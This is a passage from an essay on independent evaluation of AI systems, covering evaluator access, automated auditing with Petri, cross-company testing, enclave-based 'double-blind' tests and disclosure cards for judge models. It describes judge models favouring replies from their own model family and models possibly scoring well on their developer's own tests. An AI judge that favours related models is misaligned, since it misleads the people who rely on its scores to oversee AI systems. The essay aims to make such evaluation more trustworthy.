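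Fear of losing access is probably the strongest of these pressures, since an evaluator without access has nothing to evaluate. The Forum's letter asks for protection from retaliation, including lawsuits, and for funding that continues after an unflattering report. Neither would make a company invite the same evaluator back. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) notes that safety claims still rest on tests by the companies themselves or by assessors they selected, and proposes a separate body to handle accreditation and funding. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the leading companies pay into a common fund. Such a fund makes it harder for one company to punish an evaluator, but it doesn't help when none of the companies want a particular fault measured. Only a rule about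 who chooses the evaluator would deal with access.

### Automated auditors and rival laboratories

When an evaluator uses models from the same developer as the system under test, this can affect how the test is conducted as well as its verdicts. Petri, an open-source auditing tool that Anthropic released in 2025, uses an auditor model to invent a situation, play the user and simulate any tools that the system under test tries to use. A judge model then scores the transcript. The evaluator chooses both models, so a Claude model can be tested with Claude as auditor and judge, or with non-Claude models in both roles.

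When Claude is the auditor, the judge and the system being measured, the judge may favour a model from its own family and share its mistakes. Experts can measure the judge's errors by labelling a sample of transcripts, but this doesn't show which situations the auditor missed. Suppose the system would misbehave in 100 kinds of situation, and an auditor with the same gaps thinks of only 60. If the judge recognises the misbehaviour in 45 of those, experts who read the transcripts can find the other 15, but not the 40 that the auditor never tried, because there are no transcripts of them to label.

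When an auditor is related to the system it tests, the remedy is therefore to add an unrelated auditor and see which new failures it finds. Because Petri is open source, outsiders can do this without Anthropic's help. They can also have two judges from different makers grade every transcript from two systems, as in the four-family study. Experts would still have to read some of the transcripts on which the judges disagree.

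In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran its own safety tests on the other's publicly available models. A rival has little reason to hide a system's faults, but it may have some reason to exaggerate them, or to soften its criticism when the other company is about to publish its own findings.

A company's tests can be biased even if its staff are scrupulous. The company develops the tests while working on its own models, so those models may have learned, directly or indirectly, to do well on them. The tests can also be biased against the company's models, because companies often build tests around failures they have already seen in their own systems.

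Running both companies' tests on both companies' models helps to separate this effect from real differences. Suppose company A's model fails 5% of A's tests and company B's model fails 9%, while on B's tests A's model fails 12% and B's fails 10%. A's model leads by four points on A's tests, and B's leads by two on B's tests. Half the sum of these leads, three points, is the average advantage a model has when its own company's tests are used. Half the difference, one point, is A's lead once that advantage cancels, compared with the four points a reader would see in A's report alone.

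This calculation can't show whether the home advantage comes from training, the choice of questions or a judge that favours related models. The companies would have to regrade the same replies with an unrelated judge to find out how much of the advantage comes from the original judge.

### A test that neither side could see whole

Testing a model on its developer's servers exposes the questions to the developer, but giving evaluators the model risks leaking its weights. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a test that Google DeepMind and several partners ran in August 2026 to avoid both problems. They used an enclave, a sealed computing environment in which cryptographic checks confirmed that the weights stayed hidden from the evaluators and the prompts from Google.

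According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in 2026 with unreleased prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested it with its own prompts. OpenMined's software, PySyft, handled the submission, approval and running of each side's confidential code and data. A 2024 trial by Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute had used only public material, including the old model GPT-2, so the 2026 test was the first in which both sides had confidential material at risk.

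The enclave ran on Google's own cloud, so the evaluators were relying on the cryptography to protect their prompts from Google. If the cryptography holds, it protects against leaked questions much better than a promise not to keep records.

"Double-blind" is a misleading name for it, however. In a double-blind drug trial, neither the patients nor the people who assess them know who received the drug, which stops their expectations from affecting the results. The evaluators here knew that they were testing Gemini. The enclave protects confidential information, so "mutual privacy" is a closer description. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) uses that term and argues that evaluators need confidentiality as much as developers do.

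An evaluator could also blind the grading by mixing Gemini's replies with those of other systems and removing the names. This should work fairly well with human graders but less well with a judge model, since judge models have favoured text from their own student models even when they couldn't identify it.

Secrecy also makes scoring errors harder to catch. Google couldn't see the responses either, so its staff had no way to notice if a scorer had failed a good one. In an ordinary test, the developer can look for undeserved failures and has a reason to. An enclave prevents the developer from checking, so the evaluator's own account of how often the scorer errs becomes more important.

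Evaluators can also protect against leaks without enclaves. SecureBio keeps some tasks private and regularly compares how well models do on those tasks and on the ones it shares. A model that does much better on the shared tasks may have seen them before. SecureBio also reports only summary results, so that developers can't train towards particular questions.

### What to write on an instrument

Two recent proposals list what evaluators should disclose. *Audit Cards* (2025) covers the evaluation as a whole, with six kinds of information: the auditor's identity, the scope, the methods, the access to resources, the integrity of the process and the arrangements for review. Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), in *LLJ Cards*, concentrate on judge models. They offer five cards with 45 questions:

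| Card | Questions | Examples of what it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Context | 9 | The task, its risks, the audience, the evaluators' background |
| Evaluation criteria | 9 | The concept, how the criteria were chosen, what they miss |
| Prototyping | 9 | The test set, the models and prompts tried, checks of validity |
| Pipeline | 10 | The judge model, its instructions, how it produces a score |
| Evaluation | 8 | How well the judge works, limitations, possible harms |

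Question 32 asks for the judge's family, version, size, settings and date of access, and the reason for choosing it. Question 30 asks what the judge is evaluating. No question on the cards asks how the judge and the system are related, including whether they have the same parent. This omission is odd because the guidance suggests that evaluators consider how their own nationality, class or training might affect the results.

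A reader could sometimes work out the relationship by comparing the answers to questions 30 and 32, for example if both are "Qwen". But the name of Perplexity's Decider doesn't show its links to Qwen and OpenAI, and preference leakage is even harder to spot.

The cards do include a question about whether the evaluator has checked the judge's validity and reliability, and with what measures. An evaluator could truthfully answer with a correlation from someone else's benchmark, but a reader couldn't use that to correct the reported failure rate.

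Forty-five questions are also a lot for every reported number, and most readers will want something shorter beside the result. The example below reuses the earlier case, in which a judge graded 10,000 replies and experts labelled 500 of them. The other details are invented.

| Item | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| Scorer | Judge model J, version 3, with the published instructions and no source documents |
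| Ancestry | Different maker and base model from the chatbot. The chatbot's developer used text from J version 2 in training. Other shared training data unknown |
| Label source | Two subject experts working from reference books, without seeing J's verdicts or using a chatbot |
| Calibration date | 3 November 2026, on 500 random replies from chatbot version 4.1 |
| Error rates on this system | J caught 42 of 70 failures and wrongly flagged 24 of 430 good replies |
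| Result | J flagged 12.0% of replies. Corrected failure rate 12.8%, plus or minus 2.9 points |

Raw counts are more useful than percentages here, because 60% could be based on 5 failures or 5,000. A reader given "42 of 70" can calculate that J catches about 60% of failures, with a margin of error of around 11 points.

The error rates are enough to correct the total, however J is related to the chatbot. The relationship matters for rare shared failures, like those the twin missed, because 500 labelled replies may not include any. A reader who knows that the chatbot was trained on J's text has a reason to look for such failures with a different judge.

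The accurate entry under ancestry will often be "unknown", because developers rarely publish their training data and may not know where all of it came from. Writing "unknown" is still more useful than leaving the field blank, because readers can't tell whether a blank means the evaluator investigated and found no connection or never checked.

A second organisation can check what the evaluator claims in its disclosure. The evaluator gives it the 500 replies in confidence, because publishing them would expose the questions to future training. The second organisation then relabels a random 100 without seeing the original labels and publishes how many of those labels it would change.
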